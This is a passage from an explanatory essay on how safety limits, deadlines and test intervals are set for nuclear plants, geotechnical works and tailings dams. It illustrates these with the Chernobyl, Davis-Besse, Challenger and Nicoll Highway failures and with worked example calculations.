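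The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980) explains that most action statements cover one component or subsystem at a time, because the possible combinations of failures are too numerous to list. A general rule, LCO 3.0.3, applies when no action statement fits the situation. Its 1980 model text requires a pressurised water reactor to reach hot standby within 1 hour, hot shutdown (an intermediate temperature range) within the next 6 hours, and cold shutdown within the following 30.

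For example, suppose a plant has two systems that spray water inside the containment, and its LCO gives an action for the loss of one. If both fail, LCO 3.0.3 applies. If staff repair one system in time, the plant may return to the action for a single failure, but the time allowed for that action still runs from the original discovery.

A second default in the model text is that equipment is *operable* only if it can perform its function and everything it needs for that function works, including instruments, controls, power and cooling. A pump that runs normally can therefore be inoperable because a necessary instrument has failed. Trip channels have their own LCOs, so a failed channel is a condition with its own action and deadline.

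The same reasoning applies when staff cannot take a measurement. The plant cannot assume that an unmeasured temperature is acceptable. If Millstone's usual thermometers were unavailable, staff could use others at the inlets of the heat exchangers. With no valid reading at all, they could not carry out the hourly verification, and under the 1980 wording LCO 3.0.3 would then require a shutdown. A plant has more leeway with a missed test. According to the NRC's manual, it may delay the test without declaring the equipment inoperable, provided that it evaluates and manages the risk.

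Taken literally, the definition of operable would mean that a failed diesel generator also made every pump and fan that depended on it for emergency power inoperable, each with its own deadline. To avoid this, the 1980 text applies the generator's deadline to them all, provided that their normal power supply works and all the equipment that duplicates them is operable. Otherwise the reactor must shut down.

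LCO 3.0.3 is written for cases where operators know what has failed. When they do not understand the plant's state, the IAEA's rule is that they should bring the plant to a safe state without delay, though it sets no number of hours. The agency recommends including a general statement of this in the operating limits, so that an operator who shuts down a reactor because its state is unclear is following a written rule.

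### Deadlines set by judgement

Safety systems must meet the *single failure criterion*, meaning they still work if any one component fails. Plants therefore install two or more *trains*, each able to do the job. While one train is out for repair, one more failure could disable the system. The NRC calls the time allowed for repair a temporary relaxation of the criterion.

The deadline should be shorter when less protection remains. Unit 2's current licence, the NRC's *Renewed Facility Operating License*, shows this for the power supply. The plant has two circuits from the grid and two emergency diesel generators.

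| Out of service | Time allowed before shutdown must begin |
|---|---|
| One diesel generator | 72 hours, or 14 days if specified generators at Unit 3 are available |
| Both grid circuits | 24 hours to restore one |
| One grid circuit and one diesel generator | 12 hours to restore one |
| Both diesel generators | 2 hours to restore one |

When one generator fails, staff have 24 hours to either establish that the other does not have the same fault or test the other by starting it. Contaminated fuel, for example, could stop both.

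The order of these deadlines is easier to justify than their exact lengths. The explanatory text in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), since superseded, allows one hour to shut down a reactor that has exceeded a core safety limit. Its stated reasons are the importance of leaving that condition and the lower probability of fuel damage. These reasons support a short deadline but don't show why it should be one hour rather than two.

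### Deadlines calculated from risk

A risk assessment can supply a number. Its usual measure is *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of operation. Taking a train out of service raises this frequency, and the plant is exposed to the higher value for as long as the repair lasts:

added risk = (frequency with the train out − normal frequency) × outage time

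Suppose that the normal frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year (10⁻⁵), that it rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵ with one train out, and that each outage may add at most one chance in a million (10⁻⁶) of core damage. All three figures are for illustration. Then:

longest outage = 10⁻⁶ ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁵) = 0.025 years, or about 9 days

The calculation assumes that the frequency stays constant during the outage and that nothing else fails. It also limits each outage separately, so a plant that took four such outages a year would add 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 40% of its normal annual risk. A complete assessment would limit the yearly total as well.

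Shutting down also carries risks, which the formula leaves out. In August 2012, Millstone's owner and the regional grid operator discussed the heat and expected that stopping both units would significantly affect grid stability. Reactors use the grid to power safety equipment. Cooling a reactor down also puts demands on its systems, and the NRC has approved changes that let some plants remain in hot shutdown under many LCOs instead of going on to cold shutdown.

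Under a *risk-informed completion time*, the licence keeps its fixed deadline, but the plant may calculate a longer one from its own risk assessment. The NRC's manual lists several restrictions:

- The calculated time may not exceed 30 days.
- Staff must recalculate it before any planned change to the equipment in service. After an unexpected change, they must do so within 12 hours or the fixed completion time, whichever is shorter.
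- The plant may not use it to disable a whole safety function voluntarily. After an unexpected failure it may do so only if the risk assessment still counts at least one train as functional.

Recalculation can shorten the deadline sharply. In the example, suppose another component fails on day 4 and raises the core damage frequency to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The first four days have used about 44% of the permitted risk. At the new rate, the rest lasts 1.1 days, so the deadline moves from day 9 to day 5.

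The 30-day cap matters when the modeled increase in risk is small. If the outage raised the frequency by 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, the formula would allow 73 days.

### How often to test

A standby pump can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. More frequent tests find such failures sooner, but the pump may be unable to respond to an emergency during a test. The IAEA recommends considering the use of risk assessment to optimise both test intervals and permitted outages.

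Let λ be the failure rate per hour, T the time between tests, and τ the duration of a test. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. On average the failure occurs halfway through the interval and stays hidden for T/2, so hidden failures make the pump unavailable for a fraction λT/2 of the time. Testing adds τ/T:

unavailability ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − τ/T², to zero gives the best interval:

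T = √(2τ/λ)

With a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour (about one failure in 11 years) and a two-hour test, T is 632 hours, or about 26 days.

| Interval | Hidden failures | Testing | Total unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.08% | 1.19% | 1.27% |
| 26 days | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.63% |
| 90 days | 1.08% | 0.09% | 1.17% |
| 1 year | 4.38% | 0.02% | 4.40% |

Halving or doubling the best test interval raises the unavailability by only a quarter, so a monthly test would do almost as well.

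The formula's assumptions matter more. It treats the failure rate as constant, ignores repair time, and assumes that tests cause no wear and find every failure. Unit 2's licence suggests why the last two are doubtful for diesel generators. It allows staff to lubricate an engine before a test and, in the routine start test, to let it idle and accelerate gradually, as the manufacturer recommends. A gradual start cannot show that the generator would be ready fast enough in an emergency, so a separate test requires it to reach 90% of its rated speed within 15 seconds.

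Suppose the routine test misses one failure in ten, and only a full test every two years would find it. These missed failures alone would make the equipment unavailable about 0.9% of the time, however often the routine test was run. That is more than the total of 0.63% at the supposed best interval.

Unit 2's licence still specifies these tests, but a separate *surveillance frequency control programme* sets their frequency. This makes the intervals easier to adjust as failure data accumulate, although readers of the licence can no longer see how often the plant tests its generators.

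### What the risk model may leave out

The risk models behind these calculations may omit what matters most. The nine-day outage depends on how likely the remaining train is to fail. Suppose the modelled probability is 1% because the two trains are treated as independent, but the first failed because of contaminated fuel, which raises the true probability for the second to 10%. If the added risk rises in proportion, the permitted outage falls from nine days to about 22 hours, which is less than the 24 hours Unit 2 has to rule out a common fault in its generators.

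Warm seawater is a harder case because it reaches every train at once, so a spare pump does not help. Calculating a deadline would require knowing how each cooler performs above its design temperature. Dominion had no analysis of this in August 2012, so it had no sound basis for a risk-based extension.

The objection rules out a risk calculation as the only basis for a deadline. It does not show that judgement is better, because an engineer who picks 72 hours may have overlooked the same common fault and left no figures for others to check. The IAEA recommends basing operating limits on deterministic analysis, which examines a defined set of accidents, and using probabilistic analysis to complement it. The 30-day cap and the ban on voluntarily disabling a safety function follow the same approach, since they apply however small the calculated risk is.

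## What goes wrong when the quantity that matters is not measured?

Settings, deadlines and test intervals depend on readings. If operators read the wrong quantity, or cannot read the right one in time, they can stay within every limit they can see while the system moves towards an accident. This happened at a Soviet reactor, at an American reactor and in the launch of a space shuttle.

### Chernobyl: a margin the operators could not see

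A runaway chain reaction destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, while staff were testing whether a turbine could keep powering the pumps as it slowed down. Soviet experts that year blamed the operators almost entirely. The IAEA's safety advisers revised that judgement in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), which includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

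*Reactivity* measures how strongly a chain reaction tends to grow or die away. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them lowers reactivity and withdrawing them raises it. The *operating reactivity margin* is the reactivity that withdrawing every rod would add, expressed as a number of standard rods. At a margin of 30, the rods in the core absorb as much as 30 standard rods would. Unit 4 had 211 rods, many of them only partly inserted.

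The operating procedures set these limits:

| Margin | Rule |
|---|---|
| At least 26–30 rods | Steady operation at full power |
| Below 26 rods | Only with the chief engineer's authorisation |
| 15 rods | Shut down immediately |

On paper, this entry was fairly complete, with a value, an action and a deadline. The rules came in after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rules were meant to keep the power evenly distributed. The core was 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across, so distant parts of it behaved nearly like separate reactors, and operators needed some rods in the core to balance them.

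The margin also affected safety in two ways that the operators did not know about. One involved the cooling water, some of which boiled as it flowed through the core. In this type of reactor, more steam could increase reactivity, and this effect grew stronger as the margin fell. A small rise in power could then produce more steam, which raised the power further.

The rods themselves were the other danger. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing section, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully withdrawn, a column of water 1.25 metres high sat beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, so the reactivity there rose before the absorbing section arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully.

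Calculations made after the accident show how much the effect of an emergency shutdown depended on the margin. With a margin of about 30 rods, the shutdown strongly reduced reactivity. With about 15, the reduction in the first six seconds was much weaker. With 7, the shutdown added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

### How the margin was calculated

No instrument measured the margin, so a computer about 50 metres from the control console calculated it from some 4,000 inputs. The IAEA's advisers say a cycle took 10 to 15 minutes, while the Soviet commission gives 15 minutes in one passage and 5 in another. Operators could also read the rod positions themselves, correct for the uneven scale and add up the results. A low margin triggered no alarm or automatic shutdown, and the procedures did not list the margin among the important parameters.

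The night before the accident, the margin was already falling. When a reactor's power is reduced, xenon, a strong neutron absorber, builds up in the fuel for some hours. Operators withdraw rods to compensate, which uses up the margin. The commission's chronology gives these values:

| Time | Margin, in rods | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 31 | Operators start to reduce power |
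| 07:10 | 13.2 | Reactor at about half power |
| 15:20 | 16.8 | Test postponed at the request of the grid controller in Kiev |
| 23:10 | 26 | Operators resume the power reduction |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 8 | 34 seconds before the test begins |

Nobody in the control room had the last figure, which specialists at another plant calculated after the accident from data on magnetic tape. The computer had become unreliable during the test period, and system restarts stopped its recording programme three times in the last hour. The advisers think the operator likely did not know the margin during the critical part of the test, though he probably knew it was falling.

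The lack of any dependable figure was a bigger problem than the long calculation cycle. Between 23:10 and 01:22:30 the margin fell by 18 rods, an average of about one every seven minutes. At that rate, a result 15 minutes old would have been about two rods too high. Even if the margin fell several times faster near the end, an old result could still have shown the operators that it was near or below 15 rods.

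At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The commission could not establish why. Three seconds later, instruments signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. The advisers consider the insertion of the fully withdrawn rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but say nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

### Would a display have been enough?

The previous morning suggests that it would not, because the operators had a figure of 13.2 then and the reactor kept running for hours. The commission counts this as a deliberate violation, though not as a cause of the accident. The case is not clear-cut, because according to the operating log, the calculation had left out 12 automatic control rods. Nuclear Engineering International published an argument that these partly inserted rods guaranteed a margin of at least 15. The procedures did not tell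 staff what to do when the calculation was unreliable. Under the American default rule described earlier, a plant that cannot verify a limit has to shut down.

An operator who thought the margin only helped balance the power had little reason to treat 13 rods as an emergency. Physicists had discovered the effect of the graphite in late 1983, during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4 itself and of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. In 1984 the chief design organisation told the plants that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core, but nobody imposed the restriction or changed the procedures.

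That proposal also exposed a weakness in the definition of the margin. The commission worked out that a reactor could have complied with the proposal at a margin of 3 to 5 rods, far below the shutdown limit of 15. A margin of 30 could come from about 100 rods inserted 1.4 metres, or from 30 rods fully inserted with nearly all the rest withdrawn. In the second arrangement, many more rods would have water beneath them. The advisers therefore questioned whether the margin was the right quantity, since it measures absorption without specifying where the rods are.

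The prescribed action was also flawed, because operators had to shut the reactor down at a margin of 15 rods, but a shutdown became more dangerous the further the margin fell below 15. A reactor could reach that state without operator error. The commission describes a reactor running at full power with a margin of 26 rods when an automatic system cuts its power. About an hour later, xenon could bring the margin below 15, and a shutdown could then repeat the events of 26 April.

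The advisers still severely criticized some of the operators' actions. The operators had gone ahead with the test at less than a third of the planned power and changed it on the spot. But automatic protection at a safe margin would have worked even if the operators misunderstood the limit. Representatives of the institute responsible for the reactor's science conceded in 1990 that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions".

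After the accident, the Soviet authorities raised the shutdown limit to 30 rods and the normal margin to between 43 and 48. They had the margin recalculated every five minutes and displayed in the control room. They also replaced the rods with a design that left no water column underneath, and added a separate set of 24 fast rods.

Chernobyl lacked the first of the six items, a quantity that operators could read. It also lacked a dependable version of the third, the check and its interval.

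### Davis-Besse: a limit of zero with nothing to measure it

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the measured leak rate stayed within its limit while acid ate into the lid of the reactor vessel. In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers were repairing a tube in the lid when the tube tipped sideways. Some 6.5 inches (17 cm) of steel should have held it in place, but next to it the workers found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went all the way through the steel. While the reactor was running, only a thin stainless steel lining had held in the coolant there, at a normal operating pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch (15 megapascals), and the lining was not designed to do so.

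The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* traces the damage mainly to a crack in a nozzle, one of the tubes through which the control rods enter the vessel. The coolant in a pressurised water reactor contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. When coolant leaks out, the water flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry acid crystals do little harm, but a wet solution can corrode carbon steel quickly.

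The plant's technical specifications had two relevant limits:

- Leakage through the pressure boundary itself, meaning through the metal of the vessel, its pipes or its nozzles, had to be zero. If staff identified any, they had to shut the reactor down at once.
- *Unidentified* leakage, whose source staff did not know, could not exceed 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute.

Staff estimated the second quantity from a balance of the water in the coolant system, subtracting leaks they had already identified, such as water seeping through a relief valve into a collecting tank. The remainder was a single figure that could combine leakage from a loose flange, a worn valve and a cracked nozzle. A nozzle leak of a hundredth of a gallon a minute would break the first limit, which was zero, but the total could still be far below the second limit. Staff therefore had to find the crack by other means to know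 that the first limit had been broken.

| Period | Unidentified leakage, gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| Before late 1998 | Normally below 0.1 |
| Last four months of 1998 | Roughly a tenfold rise |
| April 1999 | Above 0.75, the plant's own monitoring criterion |
| May 1999 to February 2002 | 0.1–0.3 |

The highest monthly average was 0.8, so the plant stayed within the limit, but the limit was far too loose to protect the steel from acid. Tests had shown that a boric acid solution leaking too slowly for the installed systems to measure directly could remove about 4 inches (10 cm) of steel a year. At that rate, acid would get through the 6.63-inch lid in about 20 months, though the actual corrosion probably took several years.

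### The other signs, and what staff did about them

The leak left traces elsewhere. Air coolers inside the containment clogged with boric acid, and staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. Staff also changed the air filters on the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks. They had done this once a month until late 1998, but then often had to do it every week or two, and sometimes daily. In May 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown material. A laboratory found rust in it, in particles so fine that they had probably come from a very small steam leak.

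Staff responded to these signs, but only by restoring the equipment that had clogged. An engineer watched the air pressure in the coolers, which fell as acid built up, and arranged a cleaning when it approached 1.4 inches of water. This procedure had a measured quantity, a threshold and an action, as a good limit should. But the pressure showed only whether the coolers could still remove heat, not where the acid was coming from. The cleaning became so routine that staff scheduled other maintenance around it.

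The plant also installed extra filters in the containment, moved the points where the monitors drew their air, and in 2001 disconnected an iodine monitor whose filter clogged easily. Moving the sampling points reduced filter changes but seemed to make the monitors worse at detecting leaks. From 1998 to 2002, low air flow or saturated detectors put the monitors out of action hundreds of times, and the task force concluded that the monitors no longer served their purpose. The licence had sometimes required a shutdown within six hours if staff took one set of monitors out of service while the other was unavailable. At the plant's request, the NRC relaxed that requirement in November 1999.

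The plant's staff relied on two innocent explanations for the acid. In October 1998 the plant had altered the pipes of its relief valves, so that any seepage escaped into the containment instead of the tank. This probably accounted for part of the increase in leakage, but the steam from those valves contained much less boron than the main coolant, so it was a poor explanation for so much acid. When the plant restored the pipes in May 1999, leakage fell but settled at three to five times its 1995–98 average.

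The second explanation was that the deposits on the lid came from the flanges above it, which had leaked for years. But staff found no flange leaks in the 1996 refuelling outage and only minor ones in 1998, while the deposits kept growing. Some of the deposits were red or brown, a sign of corroding steel. The cameras could reach only part of the lid, 50–60% by an engineer's estimate in 1996, and the centre was the hardest part to see.

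The plant had a procedure for rising leakage, called "RCS Leakage Management", which set action levels. An internal safety group reviewed its use in August 1999 and found that nobody had really taken responsibility for it. The group's main concern was how staff had classified the leak rate and what they should have done as a result. It also found weaknesses in the procedure, but the task force saw no improvement afterwards.

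Neither the technical specifications nor the NRC's guide on leak detection covered a clear increase in leakage that stayed below 1 gallon a minute, and neither required any particular response to a leak alarm. The plant also had a programme for controlling acid corrosion, but staff left deposits on the lid that its procedure required them to remove. Poor measurement and poor discipline both contributed to the failure. Better instruments alone might not have prevented it, because staff already had an explanation for such readings.

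The zero limit lacked the first item, a measurement that could show a breach. When the leak rate rose and rust appeared on the filters, there was no effective fourth item, an action to find the source.

### Action levels below the limit

The task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002, and senior managers endorsed 49 of them that November, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The task force wanted requirements that could distinguish leakage through the metal from other unidentified leakage. It also asked for action levels at which NRC inspectors would become more involved as leakage increased, and for checks on whether plants' alarm procedures helped staff find the source.

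As part of the follow-up, *Barrier Integrity Research Program*, by Kupperman, Sheen and colleagues, reviewed experiments and models relating crack size to leak rate to see whether changing the leakage requirements would improve safety.

In September 2006, the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an association of plant operators, addressed the problem with one report on calculating the leak rate and another, WCAP-16465, on standard action levels and responses. The NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, for Information Only* (2007) lists the two together. The second depends on the first, because an action level of a few hundredths of a gallon a minute is useful only if the leak rate is calculated consistently from day to day.

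A statistical baseline lets staff act on such small changes. They collect readings from a period when the system is known to be tight, then calculate the average and the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely the readings scatter. The example below is invented and does not use the Owners Group's thresholds. It applies three common rules from industrial quality control to a plant with a baseline average of 0.05 gallons a minute and a standard deviation of 0.02.

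| Level | Rule | Threshold in the example | Chance of a false alarm | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine readings in a row above the average | 0.05 | 0.20% | Check the calculation and compare other signs |
| 2 | Two of three readings more than two standard deviations above the average | 0.09 | 0.15% | Test the air filters for boron and iron, and search accessible areas |
| 3 | One reading more than three standard deviations above the average | 0.11 | 0.13% | Enter the containment to find the source, with a deadline for shutdown if the search fails |

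The false-alarm figures apply to any one set of nine, three or one readings, and are calculated for independent readings that follow a normal distribution. The chance of a false alarm at level 1 is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. The three rules are about equally unlikely to give a false alarm, but level 1 detects a small, lasting increase, while level 3 detects a sudden jump.

Suppose daily readings over two weeks are 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.06, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.08, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. Every reading from day 2 onwards is above the average, so the plant reaches level 1 on day 10. Readings of 0.10 on days 11 and 13 bring it to level 2. The reading of 0.12 on day 14, still only 12% of the licence limit, brings it to level 3.

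From May 1999 onwards, leakage at Davis-Besse was three to five times the earlier average, which is the kind of change such rules should detect. But if staff calculate a new baseline after each refuelling, a persistent leak becomes part of the normal average. A baseline taken after 1999 from readings of 0.1 to 0.3 would have hidden the problem. A plant therefore also needs fixed thresholds, or a baseline that staff must not reset until they have found the source of the leak.

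The other weakness is that a leak can be too small to change the reading at all. The NRC's *Inspection Manual* recommends timely leak readings with alarm settings and action levels for the thin tubes in steam generators, but warns that a tube may burst with little or no leakage beforehand. The acid on the lid needed its own rule, such as inspecting the bare metal whenever rust appeared on the filters, and neither a lower leak limit nor a better baseline can replace that rule.

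### Challenger: a known danger with no launch limit

Davis-Besse had a limit on leakage, but it was too loose to protect the steel. The space shuttle Challenger had no launch limit on the temperature of its booster joints, which was the temperature that mattered. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint.

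NASA's *launch commit criteria*, the conditions required for a shuttle to take off, set a minimum air temperature of 31 °F (−1 °C) but no minimum temperature for the booster joints. The air was about 36 °F (2 °C) when Challenger launched, so the launch met the temperature rule, although no earlier shuttle had taken off in weather nearly as cold.

Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold, and an O-ring has to spring back fast enough to fill the gap that opens in the joint when the rocket ignites. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had tested this in 1985. At 100 °F (38 °C) the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75 °F (24 °C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F (10 °C) it had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Gas had also got past some of the main O-rings on the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the joints were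 at about 53 °F (12 °C).

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53 °F or warmer. That would have been a usable limit, but they had taken it from the coldest flight so far and could not show at what temperature the seal would fail. NASA managers pointed out that gas had also passed an O-ring on a much warmer flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA, objected that the engineers were proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the flight.

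The objection about the warm flight was weaker than it seemed, because it relied on comparing only flights with O-ring problems. When the commission looked at all the flights, it found that O-rings had shown heat damage or soot on four of the 21 launches at 61 °F (16 °C) or above, and on every launch below that temperature. This was enough to justify a cautious limit until further tests could support a lower one, though it did not establish an exact limit either.

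Mulloy was right about the rules. Nobody had used the 1985 tests to set a launch criterion while there was time to debate the number. Without one, the engineers had to argue for a limit in a single evening, and the launch went ahead when they could not prove their case. Challenger lacked the first two of the six items: a requirement to measure joint temperature and a minimum value for it.

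## How is it done where nothing can be switched off?

Stopping work doesn't remove the load of soil on the wall of a deep excavation, or of wet mining waste on a dam, whereas operators can shut down a reactor and NASA could have postponed Challenger's launch. To make these structures safe, people have to add props, drill drains or put soil back, all of which takes time. Engineers therefore need to choose the response and have the materials ready before work starts.

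### The observational method

Ground is also harder to know than steel, because boreholes sample only a small part of it. Designing for the worst ground that might be there is expensive, while designing for the likeliest ground is dangerous if nobody checks. The American soil engineer Ralph Peck described a way between the two in a 1969 lecture. That lecture brought the *observational method* wide recognition, according to ICE's *What is the observational method?*, an explanation from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers. The method has eight steps:

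1. Explore the site well enough to know the general nature and properties of the ground.
2. Assess the most probable conditions and the worst conceivable departures from them.
3. Design for the most probable conditions.
4. Choose what to measure during construction, and calculate the values expected under those conditions.
5. Calculate the same quantities for the worst conditions compatible with the data.
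6. Choose in advance an action or design change for every significant departure that anyone can foresee.
7. Take the measurements and assess the actual conditions.
8. Change the design to suit them.

Steps 4 and 5 give engineers a scale for judging each reading. Suppose they expect a wall to move 20 mm by a certain stage, or 60 mm in the worst ground. A reading of 45 mm then suggests that the ground is closer to the worst case, and the engineers take the action they chose in step 6, such as adding a row of props.

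Peck warned designers not to use the method unless they had a plan for every unfavourable situation the observations might reveal. The observations had to be reliable, show what mattered, and reach people in a form that encouraged prompt action. He also saw a difficulty with progressive failure, in which one part gives way and overloads the next.

Engineers can replace the rough judgement about 45 mm with a calculation. *2nd generation of Eurocode 7*, a paper on the European design standard for the ground, describes the method as particularly open to probabilistic treatment, because measured movements can feed into *Bayesian updating*, which revises a probability as data arrive. For example, suppose that engineers see a 10% chance that the ground is weak. Movement above 40 mm has an 80% chance of occurring in weak ground and a 10% chance in normal ground. If the wall then moves more than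 40 mm:

probability of weak ground = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

### What Eurocode 7 requires before work starts

Engineers had used the method safely for decades before any code explicitly provided for it. Eurocode 7 was the first to do so, according to O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, in *The Observational Method*. Its 2004 edition gives the method only 221 words, against 12 pages for design by calculation, but those few words cover most of what a usable limit needs. Before construction starts, the designers must:

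- set acceptable limits of behaviour;
- assess the range of possible behaviour, and show that the structure has an acceptable probability of staying within the limits;
- plan monitoring that will reveal a breach early enough, and at short enough intervals, for contingency actions to succeed;
- make sure that the instruments and the analysis are fast enough for the speed at which the structure could change;
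- prepare a plan of contingency actions.

CEN, the European standards body, published the current edition of *Eurocode 7* in 2024, and countries are still moving to it from the first edition. The observational method is still an accepted way to show that a structure meets its requirements, alongside calculation, prescriptive rules and testing. Designers must now also produce a series of plans for carrying out the design on site, according to *Implementation of design during execution and service life*, a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

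The timing requirements amount to an inequality:

time from action level to failure > interval between readings + time to analyse and decide + time to act

Suppose a wall moves 5 mm a day and would fail at 100 mm. Staff read the instruments every three days, need one day to analyse the readings and decide, and need six days to install extra props. The wall may pass the action level just after a reading, so up to ten days can pass before the props are in place. The wall moves 50 mm in that time, so the action level can be no higher than 50 mm. With daily readings, it could be 60 mm. The same reasoning applies to a reactor's trip setpoint, but over seconds rather than days. A wall close to failure usually speeds up, so the calculation should use the fastest plausible rate rather than the current one.

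### Trigger action response plans

Mines use a similar tool for the dams that hold *tailings*, the wet, finely ground waste left after ore is processed. A review convened by the UN Environment Programme, a mining industry council and an investors' group wrote the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management (2020) after the Brumadinho disaster described below. The standard requires operators to respond promptly when a dam performs outside the expected range, using *trigger action response plans* (TARPs) or other critical controls. A TARP sets several trigger levels in advance, usually marked by colours, and assigns a response to each.

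The plan below is invented, but it shows the logic. It is for a dam that becomes less stable as the water inside it rises, because water pressure pushes the grains apart and reduces the friction between them. The *factor of safety* is the strength available along a possible slip surface divided by the stress that tends to cause sliding:

factor of safety = (σ − u) × tan φ ÷ τ

Here σ is the pressure of the material above the slip surface, u the water pressure, φ the friction angle and τ the sliding stress. If σ is 300 kilopascals, tan φ is 0.65 and τ is 100 kilopascals, the factor falls to 1, the point of failure, when the water stands 14.9 metres above the slip surface. Gauges called piezometers measure the water pressure, which gives the height of the water.

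| Level | Water height | Factor of safety | Action | Responsible | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 7 m | Above 1.5 | Routine readings | Technician | Weekly |
| Yellow | 7–10 m | 1.5–1.3 | Compare neighbouring gauges, then read daily | Dam engineer | Within 24 hours |
| Orange | 10–13 m | 1.3–1.1 | Stop adding waste and drill drains | Mine manager | Decide within 24 hours, drains working 10 days later |
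| Red | Above 13 m | Below 1.1 | Clear everyone from the area downstream | Whoever is on duty, without asking permission | Immediately |

If the water rises by 0.25 metres a day, the dam has almost 20 days between orange and failure. The drains take at most 12 days, including a day between readings and a day to decide. Only about a week remains after red, which is too short for drains but long enough to move people. If heavy rain doubles the rate, less than ten days remain after orange and the drains come too late. The plan therefore also needs a trigger for the rate of rise.

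The formula assumes that the material keeps its strength as it starts to deform, which is not true of all tailings.

### Nicoll Highway: raising the alarm level

On 20 April 2004, an excavation for a metro tunnel caved in beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway. Four people died, and part of the road sank by as much as 13 metres. The pit was about 30 metres deep and 20 wide, in soft marine clay. Steel props called *struts* ran across it at nine levels, between concrete walls 0.8 metres thick. Horizontal beams called *walers* spread the struts' force along the walls.

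The official inquiry blamed two design errors, which left both the walls and the connections between struts and walers too weak, according to the Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005). The walls were too weak because a software setting did not allow for how rising water pressure weakens soft clay under load. *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) estimates that the setting overstated the clay's strength by about 18%. This changed the calculated force on the wall by only about 4% at any one stage of digging, but the errors accumulated, and the predicted wall movement was only about half of what the correct method gave.

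Before the Nicoll Highway collapse, inclinometers tracked how far the walls moved sideways. The project had alert, action and alarm levels for the largest movement. The wall passed the alarm level, and the project relaxed that level twice. *Revisiting Lessons Learned from the Nicoll Highway Collapse* (Ng, 2021) reports that the wall had moved more than 400 mm by the time of the collapse.

Each time, engineers justified the higher level with a *back analysis*, which means adjusting a model's inputs until its output matches the measurements. They lowered the assumed strength of the clay until the model produced the largest movement they had measured. But many combinations of inputs can reproduce one number. The combination they chose did not reproduce the curve of the wall, and it predicted higher forces in the struts while the measured forces were falling. The committee said that the analysis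 had to assess safety, and became treacherous once it turned into "a curve fitting exercise" to justify more digging. All the experts at the inquiry agreed that, based on the second back analysis, work in that area should not have continued.

The early breaches should have cast doubt on the design, because the software error would cause extra movement. An outside expert had pointed out the error early in 2004. Senior technical staff at the Land Transport Authority, which owned the project, also warned that it was serious, but the builder disagreed and senior managers took no action.

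Changing a prediction during construction is a normal part of Peck's method, but a new prediction of how far a wall will move does not increase the movement the wall can withstand. Before the alarm level was raised, someone independent of the designers needed to check that the walls, struts and connections could carry the forces at the new level, and digging should have stopped during that check. At the Millstone reactor, the old seawater limit stayed in force for almost a year while the NRC reviewed whether the equipment could handle a higher one.

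### What the other readings showed

The largest movement was also the wrong quantity for protecting the wall. As Endicott points out, such a limit protects the surrounding ground and buildings, whereas a wall in bending needs a limit on how sharply it curves. This wall could bend to a radius of about 200 metres and still spring back. For a gentle curve:

bulge = length² ÷ (8 × radius)

A wall bent to a radius of 200 metres bulges by 25 cm if the bend spans 20 metres of wall, but by only 6 cm if it spans 10 metres. A wall could therefore suffer permanent damage at very different amounts of movement. The inclinometer readings were enough to calculate the curve, and they showed that part of the wall had bent permanently weeks before the collapse.

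A movement limit for another part of the structure could have been based on its capacity. Before digging, the builder had injected two slabs of grout into the clay near the bottom of the pit, to act as buried props. *A Case Study of Observational Method for a Failed Geotechnical Excavation* (Iwasaki, 2011) cites laboratory tests in which such grout could be compressed by about 2% at most. With a factor of safety of 2, the limit is 1% of the pit's width, or about 20 cm for both walls together. At the upper slab, the walls had moved inwards by a total of 20 cm after the sixth level of struts and 35 cm after the eighth. Iwasaki's limit relies on test results from 2008, after the excavation, but similar tests beforehand could have provided one.

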